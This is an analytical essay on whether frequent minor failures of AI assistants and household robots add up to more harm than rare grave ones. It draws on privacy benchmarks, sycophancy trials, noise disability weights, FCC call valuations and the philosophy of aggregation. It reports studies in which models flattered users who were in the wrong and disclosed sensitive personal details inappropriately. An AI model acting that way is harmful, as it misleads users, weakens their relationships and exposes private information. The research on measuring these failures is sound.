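iRobot's agreement dealt with children by encouraging testers to keep them, and anything else sensitive, out of any space where the vacuum was working. Parents would have had to do this several times a week for weeks, in return for gift cards worth $30 to $120. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told MIT Technology Review that such agreements make one person consent for everyone in the home.

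NEO's safeguards do more for visitors. Its lights change colour, which helps visitors who know what the colour means, and 1X says it will blur people who visit. But even a small share of sessions could involve many people who never agreed. 1X's factory can initially make up to 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 owners each booked one session a week, and a guest or child was in view during 1 session in 10, an employee would see somebody who hadn't agreed in 52,000 sessions a year.

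If the blurring works and 1X doesn't keep the video, most of those sessions may do no harm, and the total harm per year could be small even with many sessions. An unblurred recording that Tau uses for training needs a higher severity weight, because the training data then includes the visitor's face, and the visitor may never find out.

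## Experiments on whether minor failures do harm

Experimenters can find out how the same people would have fared with a better-behaved system, because they randomly assign people to different versions. Usage records and incident reports can't show this. Tests of models measure how often they go wrong in set situations (p in the expected-harm formula), and trials with people measure whether a failure harms them (s).

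### Tests of discretion and household manners

Many tests of discretion rely on *contextual integrity*, an account of privacy that Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that every setting has norms about who may share what kind of information about whom, with whom and on what terms. A disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. If a patient tells her doctor about a rash and an assistant mentions it in an email to her landlord, the assistant has violated her privacy, even if the landlord forgets it.

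In 2025 Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories, a test that gives a model an invented user's profile and a task to carry out. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), which reviews such tests, the models often disclosed sensitive details inappropriately. As with other benchmarks, the failure rate in real use also depends on how often tasks create an occasion for such a leak.

Assistants now store a lot of private information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the entries without a request from the user, and 28 of the users (35 per cent) had health information in memory. These figures don't show how often ChatGPT passed on any of what it stored.

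Some of this harm seems to take little training to prevent. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on about 700 artificial examples of what to share and what to withhold. The models then made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures, performed their tasks as well as before, and also improved on a separate privacy test. If this also holds in commercial products, it supports the priority claim.

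*NormAct* (2026) tests whether a model acting as a household robot follows unstated social norms. The model receives a simulated scene from the robot's viewpoint and an ordinary goal. It has to infer that it should not interrupt people, enter a private room or leave a dish it has used unwashed. The test scores the goal and the norm separately, so a robot that fetches a cup by pushing between two people who are talking would pass on the goal and fail on the norm.

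*LUDIUS* (2026), another household test, states the family's rules in advance. A model might obey such a rule only because it matches ordinary custom, so the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes that GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok models had handled correctly, then ran the models again. In some cases the models followed the reversed rule. Families may be able to prevent some discourtesies just by telling the robot what they want, though 11 episodes, all chosen from earlier successes, are weak evidence.

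### Flattery and apologies

Flattery is the only minor failure for which both a test score and a rate from real use exist, and the two differ widely. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average.

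By contrast, Anthropic examined real conversations with Claude and found sycophancy in 9 per cent of those that sought personal guidance, or about 1 in 190 of all conversations. The studies differ in their models, criteria and questions, since all the Reddit posters had behaved badly and most users of an assistant have not. Applying the 51 per cent rate to all conversations could overstate the amount of flattery about a hundredfold.

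Cheng and colleagues also measured how flattery affects people in three experiments, the last of which they added for the version published in *Science* in 2026. In each, one group got replies that endorsed what the person had done and another got replies that disapproved of it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

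| Experiment | Participants | Change in "I was right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat of eight turns about a real past quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which comes closest to ordinary use, but a change of half a point on a seven-point scale is still noticeable after one conversation. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 75 per cent of participants who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who were flattered.

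Tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. A flattering reply in a neutral, machine-like style had about the same effect on people's willingness to make amends as one in a warm style. The harm came from what the assistant endorsed rather than how politely it replied, which matters for anyone who counts curt replies as the typical minor failure. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to use the assistant again, so they would probably not have complained.

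Because the experiments compared flattery with disapproval, it is hard to tell which of the two caused these effects. The entire 25-point gap in apologies could be a benefit of criticism, with the flattered group behaving as they would have without any chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group; they had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral comparison. Their neutral chatbot set out several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass by the model removed any leftover praise. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict once. Those who got the flattering version didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who got the neutral one. Blame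 and willingness to apologise are different measures, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it is a reason to suspect that part of their effect came from the scolding.

### Rude and interrupting machines

Evidence on rudeness is much weaker. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) studied people navigating an on-screen map with help from a chatbot that was either friendly or direct. Those who used the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation and more successful at the task. But a third group, which received step-by-step instructions and no chatbot, did best. Conversation itself seems to have been a handicap for that task, and a designer who improved only the chatbot's tone would have missed this.

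People also disagree about what is rude. One participant in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) felt "offended and kinda upset" by a chatbot that challenged its users. Others called it snarky or crass, and some found it playful. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), which tested a cursing robot, cites earlier work in which people found a robot's swearing more funny than offensive and had no lasting emotional response, at least in the United States. A single severity weight for "rude remark" would average the reactions of people who are hurt, people who don't care and people who enjoy it.

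Studies with physical robots tend to be small, because somebody has to run the robot for each participant. In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot conducted mock job interviews, either with encouragement or with lines such as "What do you mean? Don't be ambiguous." The study had 28 students in four conditions, so seven in each. Only a very large effect could be detected reliably in groups of that size.

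The timing of the questions limits what most of these studies can find. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), for example, participants rate statements such as "The robot interrupted me unnecessarily" from 1 to 5 right after meeting the robot. Their ratings record any annoyance they feel at the time, but they are not asked the next morning whether they still remember it.

Rudeness toward an AI system may also spread to people who never used it. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), some participants blamed ChatGPT for poor performance and others praised it. They then drafted an email to a subordinate who had missed a required test. Raters gave the blaming group's emails an average hostility score of 2.08, against 1.21 for the praising group's. The participants supplied the harsh words, and the email was an exercise. Still, if a frustrating assistant leads people to snap at it and then at a colleague,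 a survey of users would miss the harm to the colleague.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of repeated chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

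Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of either variation. Participants who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, but they chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have had more reason to chat. The experiment also compared only different ways of using a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

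For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or, as a control, playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find a difference over a similar period. In their main trial, with 1,364 American participants, three groups held 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had no chatbot. Afterwards the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared people with the chatbot, which made them feel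 nearly as well understood as friends and family did.

This gap corresponds to an *effect size* of 0.20, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

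Whether a trial can detect an effect that small depends mainly on how many people take part. The last column below shows a rough calculation of the smallest effect each study would detect four times in five, assuming equal groups and one measurement per person. Some studies measured people repeatedly, which makes them somewhat more sensitive than the column shows.

| Study | People | Duration | Comparison | Smallest effect usually detected |
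|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 | one chat | flattering or disapproving AI | 0.20 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | flattering or neutral AI | 0.21 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | any two of text, neutral voice and engaging voice | 0.22 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | companion chatbot or word games | 0.41 |
| Yang and colleagues | 28 | a mock interview | supportive or challenging robot | 1.1 |

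If talking to Replika had an effect of 0.20, a study of 183 people would miss it about seven times in ten. Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on the average person but weak evidence against a small one. An effect of 0.02 could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, but a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Current trials are too small to detect the smallest harms that the nuisance claim relies on.

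### Getting used to it, or not

A person who encounters the same minor failure every day may stop noticing it (*habituation*), or each occurrence may add to the harm (*accumulation*). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both in one trial.

Researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people found the warm versions less engaging than at first and partly because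 they found the cold ones more engaging. People rated the versions about equally helpful throughout.

A cold, formal chatbot isn't necessarily rude, but it is the closest thing to a curt assistant in these long trials, and its users adapted. If the initial 11-point gap measures the harm coldness does in one conversation, multiplying it by one conversation on each of 260 weekdays gives 2,860 points per user. If the gap instead kept shrinking at the observed rate, it would reach zero after about 30 conversations and the total would be about 170, so the simple multiplication would overstate the harm about 17 times.

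Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness increased for every version of the AI, and faster for the warm ones, even though participants felt less and less understood. A one-week study would underestimate it. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be ordinary regret that something was over.

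These results suggest that manner and substance should be considered separately. People get used to an unfriendly tone, and perhaps to a robot that beeps too much, but they may not get used to an assistant that changes what they expect from friends, because they don't experience this as a nuisance. Nobody has yet followed people long enough to be sure of either.

### From a fifth of a point to millions of users

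Ibrahim and colleagues write that small effects on individuals, like those in their study, can accumulate into "meaningful consequences" across hundreds of millions of users. This is close to the nuisance claim, and the 0.19-point drop in satisfaction can show what would have to be true for that claim to hold.

Suppose that 100 million people regularly ask a flattering assistant for personal advice, and that each is 0.19 points less satisfied with their social life than they would be with a neutral assistant. As an arbitrary severity weight, assume that spending a year at the bottom of the seven-point scale instead of the top is as bad as losing a tenth of a year of life. A one-point drop for a year is then as bad as losing a sixtieth of a year, and the harm to each user from flattery is equivalent to losing a little over a day of life per year.

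The total depends on what happens after the third week, when the trial ended:

| What happens to the 0.19-point drop | Loss in the first year | Equivalent deaths, at 40 years each |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears after three weeks | about 18,000 person-years | about 460 |
| It stays the same all year | about 317,000 person-years | about 7,900 |
| It grows by 0.19 points every three weeks | about 2.7 million person-years | about 69,000 |

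The last row is hard to believe, because it implies that the average user would be more than three points less satisfied by December. But if the effect accumulated more slowly, the total could fall anywhere between the second and third rows. With about 340 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be as small as a quarter of the measured one or nearly twice as large. Using a weight of a hundredth of a year instead of a tenth would divide every total by ten.

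The trial also exposed people to far more flattery than most assistants would. The researchers instructed its chatbot to agree every time and chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. If the harm is proportional to the share of flattering conversations, Claude's rate of 9 per cent would reduce the 7,900 equivalent deaths in the middle row to about 710. The number might be lower still, since occasional flattery may not change what people expect from their friends.

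People also felt better understood by the flattering chatbot, and in a separate experiment with 500 participants, 54.6 per cent chose it over the neutral and challenging versions. A fair estimate of the chatbot's overall effect would weigh that enjoyment against the drop in satisfaction. It is uncertain whether the net effect is harmful or beneficial, and how large it is.

In an earlier invented example, ChatGPT's bad replies to people in crisis caused between 62 and 6,200 avoidable deaths a year. The total for flattery, even after the correction for dose, lies inside that range. So flattery could plausibly do more harm than the failures in life-or-death conversations, or much less. A year-long trial with an assistant no more flattering than the ones people use would narrow the range more than another count of how often assistants flatter.

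## How public bodies put a value on nuisance

The estimate of harm from flattery depended on an arbitrary severity weight, and so did the comparison between lost car keys and deaths in the household robot example. Health officials have had to choose such weights for traffic noise, which annoys millions of people and shortens some lives. They ask doctors or members of the public to rate how bad various conditions are and multiply the ratings by the number of people affected. The totals measure annoyance and death on one scale.

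### Healthy years lost to noise

The unit is the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life. The World Health Organization (WHO) adds two parts together:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The first part is the number of deaths times the years each person could still have expected to live. The second is the number of cases times how long each lasts times a *disability weight*, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). If 1,000 people spend a year with a condition weighted 0.02, they lose a total of 20 healthy years, the same loss as when one person dies 20 years early.

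WHO's *Burden of disease from environmental noise* (2011) estimated that people in western Europe lost at least a million years of healthy life annually to noise, mostly from traffic. The European Environment Agency's *Environmental noise in Europe* (2025) reached a similar total but attributed most of it to a different kind of harm.

| Harm from noise | Healthy years lost, WHO (2011) | Healthy years lost, European Environment Agency (2025) |
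|---|---|---|
| Sleep disturbance | 903,000 | 46,200 |
| High annoyance | 654,000 | 185,700 |
| Heart disease (2025: all cardiovascular disease, without deaths) | 61,000 | 32,600 |
| Type 2 diabetes | no figure | 41,300 |
| Premature death from any natural cause | no figure | 1,059,300 |
| Impaired learning in children | 45,000 | no figure |
| Tinnitus (ringing in the ears) | 22,000 | no figure |

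In the 2011 estimate, sleep disturbance and annoyance accounted for 92 per cent of the harm, and annoyance alone accounted for more than ten times as much as heart disease. These official figures are an example of the nuisance claim. Annoyance isn't a disease in the international classification, but WHO included it because the organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

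WHO gave high annoyance a "tentative" weight of 0.02 and considered anything from 0.01 to 0.12 possible. At 0.02, a loss of 654,000 healthy years implies about 32.7 million highly annoyed people. Those people would lose about 327,000 healthy years at a weight of 0.01 and 3.92 million at 0.12, which is more than twice WHO's highest estimate for all the effects of noise. At any weight in this range, noise does more harm through annoyance than through heart disease. The weight would have to be below about 0.002 for heart disease to do more.

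### Why deaths overtook annoyance

By 2025 the European Environment Agency was using lower weights, 0.011 for high annoyance and 0.010 for high sleep disturbance, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 before. Fifty years of badly disturbed sleep used to count as much as dying three and a half years early, and now count as much as dying six months early. The agency also counted fewer people affected, 16.9 million highly annoyed and 4.6 million with badly disturbed sleep, partly because its estimate covers different places and measures exposure differently from the earlier one.

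The reversal came more from a higher estimate of deaths than from the lower weights. With the old weights, the people counted in 2025 would have lost about 661,000 healthy years to annoyance and disturbed sleep, still well below the 1.06 million lost to premature death. The European Environment Agency had earlier attributed 12,000 premature deaths a year to noise. The 2025 estimate is 65,600, because it covers all natural causes of death, whereas the earlier one covered only one kind of heart disease. The 2025 figures imply a loss of about 16 years per death. At that rate, 12,000 deaths would mean about 194,000 lost years, fewer than the 232,000 lost to annoyance and disturbed sleep even at the new, lower weights.

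The break-even ratio makes the same comparison for annoyance alone. If a death counts as 16 lost years and a year of high annoyance as 0.011 of a lost year, a year of high annoyance for about 1,470 people does as much harm as one death. There were about 257 highly annoyed people for each death, so the deaths did more harm. The order would reverse again if the weight for annoyance were above 0.063, which is within the range WHO published in 2011.

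These deaths come from small increases in risk across a large population. The agency estimates that long-term noise of 50 decibels outside the home raises the risk of premature death by 3 per cent, and 65 decibels by 11 per cent. As with deaths at crosswalks, nobody can identify the people whom noise killed. The 2025 result therefore supports the risk claim much better than the nuisance claim. It also makes the two claims harder to separate, because the agency describes stress and poor sleep as the main ways noise causes disease. An annoyance that looks harmless on any one night may contribute to a heart attack years later.

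### Where the weights come from

The new weights come from a survey of 4,056 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, reported in *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* (Charalampous, Maas and Haagsma, 2024). Each person saw 13 pairs of imaginary people with different health problems and chose the healthier one in each pair. The study used these choices to estimate how far apart the conditions were, then used weights from an earlier global study to place them on the scale from 0 to 1. Severe annoyance was weighted at 0.011 and moderate annoyance at 0.006, just above mild anaemia at 0.005. Intensive care had the highest weight, at 0.761.

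The four countries largely agreed, but individuals were less consistent. People shown the same pair twice gave the same answer 78 per cent of the time if the order was unchanged and 73 per cent if it was reversed, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Random errors tend to cancel out among 4,000 people, but a large sample can't correct a question that measures the wrong thing. For example, someone might call a man kept indoors by traffic noise perfectly healthy and still think he is badly off.

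The earlier weights came mostly from experts. In one pilot study, 13 medical experts gave severe annoyance an average weight of 0.12. A later panel of 35 gave the same average, but the median was 0.07 and individual answers ranged from 0 to 0.35. WHO suggested that the averages were high because the description of annoyance included possible anxiety or trouble with thinking. The experts' average is about 11 times the weight from the 2024 survey.

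Even a tiny difference in a weight matters when millions of people are affected. WHO (2024) gives the new weight for sleep disturbance as 0.009, whereas the European Environment Agency uses 0.010. This difference changes the agency's total by about 4,600 healthy years, roughly as many as it counts for 290 premature deaths.

### Ten cents a call

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, has put a dollar value on the nuisance of scam calls. In an order published in the Federal Register (2020), it required the companies to adopt technology that checks whether a caller is using a false number. It assumed that avoiding one illegal scam call is worth ten cents, which gave a benefit of $3 billion for an estimated 30 billion such calls a year. Money lost to fraud came to another $10.5 billion, based on a survey in which 17 per cent said they had lost money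 to a phone scam in the past year.

Over time, it became harder to tell that the ten cents was an assumption. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the FCC expected a related 2023 rule to bring at least $13.5 billion a year in benefits. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) states that wasted time, nuisance and fraud cost the American economy that amount in 2020. But part of the $13.5 billion comes from the assumed ten cents per call, and nobody had measured how much the calls bothered people.

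According to the same FCC document, victims' losses to scam calls can reach $850 million a year, far below $10.5 billion. The two figures may not cover the same scams. If the lower figure is right, nuisance costs about three and a half times as much as fraud, and if the higher one is right, the ratio is reversed. An error in estimating the grave harm can therefore reverse a comparison just as easily as an error in estimating the small one.

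Comparing the calls with deaths requires a *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk across many people, not to the life of any particular person.

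At that value, the $3 billion of nuisance equals 300 deaths a year, and the break-even ratio is 100 million calls per death. At the European Environment Agency's figure of €70,000 for each healthy year lost, the death of someone with 40 years left would be worth €2.8 million. If we treat a euro as worth about a dollar, the nuisance then equals about 1,070 deaths, and the break-even ratio is 28 million calls per death. So the result also depends on the value placed on a life, even if everyone accepts the ten cents.

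### The household robots again

In the hypothetical fleet of a million household robots, wrong choices in dilemmas cause a loss of 730 person-years a year. For each method, the table gives the value at which minor failures would do as much harm.

| Way of valuing minor failures | Needed if 1 interaction in 1,000 goes wrong | Needed if 1 in 100 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy life lost per failure | 10.5 minutes | 63 seconds |
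| Disability weight for the five wasted minutes | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| People highly annoyed all year, at a weight of 0.011 | about 66,000 | about 66,000 |
| Dollars per failure, with a death at $10 million | $5 | 50 cents |

In the more careful fleet, the minor failures can't do more harm than the rare dilemmas, because the wasted minutes would need a disability weight above 2.1 and the maximum is 1. In the clumsier fleet, they would do more harm if the weight were above 0.21. That is possible, but it is 19 times the 2024 survey's weight for severe annoyance, 0.011, and higher than the experts' average of 0.12. At 0.011, the clumsier fleet's minor failures amount to only 38 person-years.

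The money method gives more support to the nuisance claim. If each minor failure is valued at ten cents, the same as an unwanted call, minor failures do far less harm than wrong choices in either fleet. But many people would pay 50 cents to avoid a five-minute search for their keys, since that is a rate of only $6 an hour. At 50 cents each, the clumsier robots' minor failures do more harm than their wrong choices.

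The third row may be the strongest case for the nuisance claim. Noise researchers ask people how annoyed they have been over the past year, and the weight of 0.011 covers the whole year, including the quiet hours. The clumsier robots each have one minor failure a day. If this leaves one person highly annoyed in one household in ten, 100,000 people across the fleet are highly annoyed, and together they lose 1,100 healthy years. That is more than is lost to the dilemmas, and 29 times the 38 person-years that the same weight gives when applied only to the wasted minutes.

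The right method depends on whether the annoyance ends when the keys turn up. A company could find out by asking its customers the standard noise question with "your robot" in place of traffic: over the past 12 months, how much has it bothered, disturbed or annoyed you? If more than about one household in 15 had a highly annoyed member, minor failures would do more harm than dilemmas in the invented fleet. But unlike people who live beside a main road, highly annoyed customers can switch off the source of the annoyance.

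These weights describe states of health, so they are better for valuing lost time and repeated disturbance than an insult or a leaked secret. A company that wanted to value insults or leaked secrets would need a new survey.

### Losses too small to count

WHO counted only people who scored above 72 on a 100-point annoyance scale, because it thought experts might agree on a clearly nonzero weight only for fairly severe cases. The cutoff was a decision about what surveys could measure and doesn't imply that milder annoyance is harmless.

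WHO's cut-off counts only people who are highly annoyed, which leaves out much of the harm. In the survey by Charalampous and colleagues, 19.4 per cent of people were moderately annoyed by noise at home and 8.3 per cent were highly annoyed. With the new weights of 0.006 for moderate annoyance and 0.011 for high annoyance, the moderately annoyed group would lose about a quarter more healthy life in total than the highly annoyed group. Counting both groups would more than double the harm from annoyance in this sample. Another 34 per cent were slightly annoyed, but the study gives no weight for them. Most minor failures by AI systems would probably fall below WHO's cut-off and would then add nothing to the total, however often they happened.

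The Smithville Telephone Company raised a similar objection with the FCC. It calculated that the $3 billion benefit came to only 55 cents per phone line per month and doubted that this justified the rule. The FCC accepted the arithmetic, since 55 cents equals five or six calls at ten cents each, but replied that it only had to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. It put the companies' running costs at between $39 million and $780 million a year, which is less than $3 billion, however small that benefit looks when divided among 455 million lines.

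That reply works well when the costs are also small sums spread over many people. It is less convincing when small losses are compared with somebody's death, and some philosophers deny that trivial losses can be added up and weighed against a life at all.

### Who bears the loss

WHO noted that housing near noisy roads is cheaper, so the harm is unevenly distributed, but mostly did not estimate the extra burden on poorer people. The national figures for 2025 also vary widely. Luxembourg loses about 770 healthy years per 100,000 people to noise and Estonia about 100, compared with a European average of 297.

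The total for the robot fleet could hide a similar difference. At the lower failure rate, the average household loses about three hours a year. If all the failures happened in a tenth of the homes, perhaps because the robots handle clutter or unfamiliar accents badly, those households would lose about 30 hours each and the rest none. The total would still be 347 person-years. A designer who looked only at that number would have no reason to prefer either pattern, though most people would think the uneven one less fair.

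Publishing the losses separately for each group would solve part of this problem, but somebody would still have to decide whether an hour lost by a person who has already lost 29 hours should count for more than someone else's first hour.

### Deciding without a weight

A regulator's decisions imply a value for annoyance, even though the regulator may refuse to set one because every available number is doubtful. In October 2025 the FCC asked whether to drop a rule that bars telemarketers from abandoning more than 3 per cent of their calls, which leave the person who answers with silence or a dead line. It asked whether such calls still frustrate people and whether callers would welcome no longer having to track them, but it proposed no price per call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule costs companies $10 million a year and prevents 500 million abandoned calls. If the FCC weighs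 only these two things, keeping the rule implies that preventing an abandoned call is worth at least two cents, and dropping it implies that it is worth less.

Leaving a harm out of a total has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. The European Environment Agency estimates that noise contributes to reading problems in more than 560,000 children, but it leaves these problems out of its total because the weights for them are very small or don't exist. Anyone who uses that total to decide which roads to make quieter will therefore give no weight to those reading problems.

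However, the implied weight is only a limit, and a regulator may have other reasons for its decision, such as a law that requires the rule. The same regulator's decisions may also imply contradictory weights. So the reply shows that anyone who makes such decisions has to trade nuisance against other things, but there may be no single correct rate of exchange.

The same reasoning applies to a company that makes household robots. In the earlier example, a year of engineering could prevent either 18.25 million minor failures or about 1.8 deaths. If the company chooses to reduce minor failures because it thinks this prevents more harm, it is treating 10 million such failures as at least as bad as one death, even if nobody there has discussed a severity weight.

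## Whether many small harms can outweigh a death

A company that treats ten million minor failures as at least as bad as one death assumes that small harms to different people add up, and that the total can exceed the loss of a life. Philosophers call this adding *aggregation*. Those who reject it for trivial harms give three different reasons:

- A death and a discourtesy have no common scale, so neither side of the comparison is larger.
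- They have a common scale, but no number of discourtesies ever adds up to a death.
- The size of the total doesn't matter, because nobody suffers it.

### Harms without a common scale

Two harms are *incommensurable* if no common scale measures both. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. One sign of this is that a slight change to one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose someone can't say whether a million blocked pavements are worse than a death. If the two were exactly equally bad, one more blocked pavement would make the pavements worse than the death. Hardly anyone thinks it would, so the two are not exactly equal.

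The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people can still compare many such options. She says they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her arguments changes an easy comparison a little at a time. Applied to pavements, it starts with one blocked pavement, which is plainly less bad than a death. Adding another can't make the two harms impossible to compare, and neither can adding the next, so a million blocked pavements must also be comparable with a death.

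*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) explains why incommensurability is little help to anyone who thinks a death is worse than any number of headaches. If the two can't be compared, the death is not worse. Suppose that killing one person would cure a vast number of headaches. The person gets no special protection under either of two rules about which acts are permissible. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, killing the person and leaving the headaches are both wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both are permissible.

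If minor harms and deaths were incommensurable, a designer would have no break-even ratio between them. The nuisance claim, that minor failures together outweigh a few deaths, would be false, and so would the claim that the deaths do more harm.

### From a death to a headache in small steps

Many people believe that any number of minor headaches is less bad than one premature death. Norcross points out that nobody would believe the same about every harm that is worse than a headache. A mild ankle sprain may be worse than a mild headache, but it isn't worse than billions of them. Enough sprains are likewise worse than one broken ankle. He builds these comparisons into a chain:

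1. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations.
2. That many mutilations are less bad than some larger number of a lesser injury, and so on down to sprained ankles.
3. That many sprained ankles are less bad than some still larger number of mild headaches.
4. "Less bad than" is *transitive*, so if A is less bad than B and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C.
5. So one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches.

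Anyone who denies that enough small harms can outweigh a death must reject a step in the chain of comparisons or give up transitivity. The natural step to reject is the one from death to lesser harms, on the grounds that death is worse than any amount of anything else. That would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone can honestly believe this.

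One could also break the chain by counting each extra headache slightly less, so that the total approaches a ceiling. If each counts 0.999999 times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed a million times the first headache. If a death is two million times as bad as the first headache, no number of headaches will outweigh it. But the ten-millionth person's headache would then count about 1/22,000 as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much, and it is hard to see why other people's headaches should make it matter less.

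Larry Temkin gave up transitivity instead, using an example by Stuart Rachels. He compared very long lives that differ only in the pain they contain. The first includes two years of excruciating torture. The second includes four years of slightly milder torture, which seems worse. In each later life the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, and each life seems worse than the one before. The last contains only a mild hangnail that lasts an enormously long time, and most people think it better than the first. If all these judgements are right, "worse than" is not transitive.

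Norcross replies that nobody can picture the last life. With 25 lives in the series, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years. Two years of torture is the same share of that life as 2.6 minutes is of an 80-year life. He also disputes Temkin's explanation that a hangnail's badness can never rise above 1 on a scale where two years of torture scores 7. If each life is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so the series can never reach a pain that scores less than 1.

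Giving up transitivity would also leave some choices with no right answer. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the legs less bad than the headaches, and the headaches less bad than the death, then whatever the driver picks, another option is better.

Norcross's chain is a strong argument, but it shows only that some number of headaches is worse than a death, and that number may be too large to matter in practice. If the chain has ten steps and each needs 100 times as many sufferers as the one before, the last step needs 10²⁰ sufferers, about a billion times as many people as have ever lived. Someone can therefore fully accept aggregation and still think the nuisance claim is false of every product anyone will ever sell.

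### Nobody suffers the total

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes the best-known case against aggregation, which comes from T. M. Scanlon, a leading contractualist. Jones is in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Many people are watching a World Cup match with up to an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

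If a billion people each missed fifteen minutes of the match, together they would lose about 28,500 person-years of football. Jones would suffer for an hour at most, and his life isn't in danger. But Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and each viewer can complain only of missing fifteen minutes. Not everyone shares his verdict, and Bertram joked that the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

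Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, took the opposite side in a more extreme case. He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in one eye. The number is a tower of exponents of about 7.6 trillion threes. He concluded that the dust specks are worse. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the same answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

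A reader who commented on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* objected that specks in a trillion different eyes are "a trillion isolated events", and that only the torture victim experiences something terrible. This differs from saying that the specks are too small to add up, because the reader could grant that the total is enormous and still deny that it gives anybody a reason to torture someone.

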